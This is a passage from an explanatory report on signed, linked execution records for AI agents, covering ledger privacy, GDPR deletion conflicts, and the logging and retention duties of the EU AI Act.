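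In the flight dispute, the third and fourth measures could leave the user dependent on the booking agency. If only the agency has the list that matches the user's request to the order it sent the airline, and the agency was at fault, it has a good reason to get rid of the list. For disputes between companies, the best choice seems to be encrypting the identifier so that only an independent auditor can decrypt it, because none of the companies can then withhold the link. The auditor would need a backup of its key, since losing the key would make it impossible to link any of the records.

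Outside witnesses can check that a log is append-only without reading any records, so a company can restrict access to the records without losing this check. However, Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that registering even a hash reveals that an interaction took place and when. A company could register its records in hourly batches to hide the exact times, but the receipts would then be less precise evidence of when each record existed.

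### Deleting data from an append-only ledger

The ECT draft's ban on deleting ledger records can conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to have their personal data deleted in certain cases and forbids companies to keep it longer than they need to. The GDPR allows exceptions, such as for data that a company needs for a legal claim or must keep under another law.

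If the ledger contains only hashes, the company can delete the content and every inclusion proof will still work. But a plain hash could still reveal a deleted result, because someone could hash a likely value such as "positive" and find a match. Salting the hash prevents this if the company deletes the salt along with the result.

Another approach is to store encrypted content in the ledger, with a separate key for each person, and delete the key on request. This is riskier because the encrypted data remains as long as the ledger does, and a forgotten copy of the key or a future weakness in the encryption would expose it.

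Neither method removes the names, task labels and times. The clinic patient's four ECTs would still show an appointment at a cancer clinic even with every medical detail removed. The company could instead register only a hash of each complete ECT and keep the ECT itself in an ordinary database, from which it can be deleted. Nobody could realistically guess a complete ECT from its hash, because the ECT includes a signature that only the agent's key can produce. This would depart from the draft, which requires the ledger to keep the ECTs.

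Deleting a whole record also leaves a gap in the history. Later records may list it as a parent, and an investigator can't tell whether the company deleted it at the patient's request or to hide a mistake. The company should log a signed note giving the date and legal reason for each deletion. It must also ask other companies to delete their copies, which is harder if agents routinely exchange records. The remaining hash may still legally count as personal data, depending partly on whether anyone can reasonably link it to the patient.

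### What the EU AI Act requires

Some companies will also have a legal duty to keep records. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but probably not flight-booking agents. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on the market, and supervise its operation.

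The requirements are more specific for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. ECTs have no standard field for any of these.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention signatures, hashes or links between records, so an ordinary editable log might satisfy it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. This is an interpretation of the Act, which doesn't explicitly require records of delegation. Linked records would help document delegation, but they wouldn't show whether a supervisor had examined a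 decision or just clicked "approve".

Developers of high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the Act's text on activemind.legal's *Article 19* page. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for companies that use the systems. Data-protection law can override this minimum, so the Act doesn't give companies general permission to keep personal data forever. A company could start a new ledger each month and delete the oldest when its retention period ends. This too would break the ECT draft's ban on deletion, and jobs that ran across two ledgers could lose their earliest records first.

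The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties:

| High-risk systems | Logging and retention duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws in Annex I cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

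The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. A system that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one of these standards had appeared, on quality management. Companies therefore can't yet rely on an official standard for what their logs should contain.

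Articles 19 and 26 set a separate rule for financial institutions, which keep their AI logs as part of the documents that financial-services law already requires. A bank therefore has to look to that law for the retention period. Kühlewind and Birkholz also cite the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, on company accounts, and the EU's payment services directive, PSD2. They describe both laws as requiring financial transactions to be attributable, authorised and auditable.

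### Which duties a signed record helps to meet

Signed, linked records would help with most of these duties, though each needs something more:

| Duty | How signed, linked records help | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Log events automatically | The agent's software can sign a record after every task | Records of errors and of actions the agent doesn't report |
| Help people identify risks and monitor the system | The links show which earlier tasks led to a bad decision | The prompts, data and results behind the hashes |
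| Keep logs for the required period | Signatures and receipts show whether anyone has changed a record | Storage for the records, and for the keys and salts needed to check them |
| Make financial transactions attributable and authorised | An ECT shows whose key signed the record | A delegation token or Permit |

Nennemann writes that ECTs "do not by themselves satisfy any specific regulatory compliance requirement". Kühlewind and Birkholz want their architecture to produce an audit trail suitable for compliance reviews, but leave an auditor to decide whether the evidence supports a company's claim that it complied.
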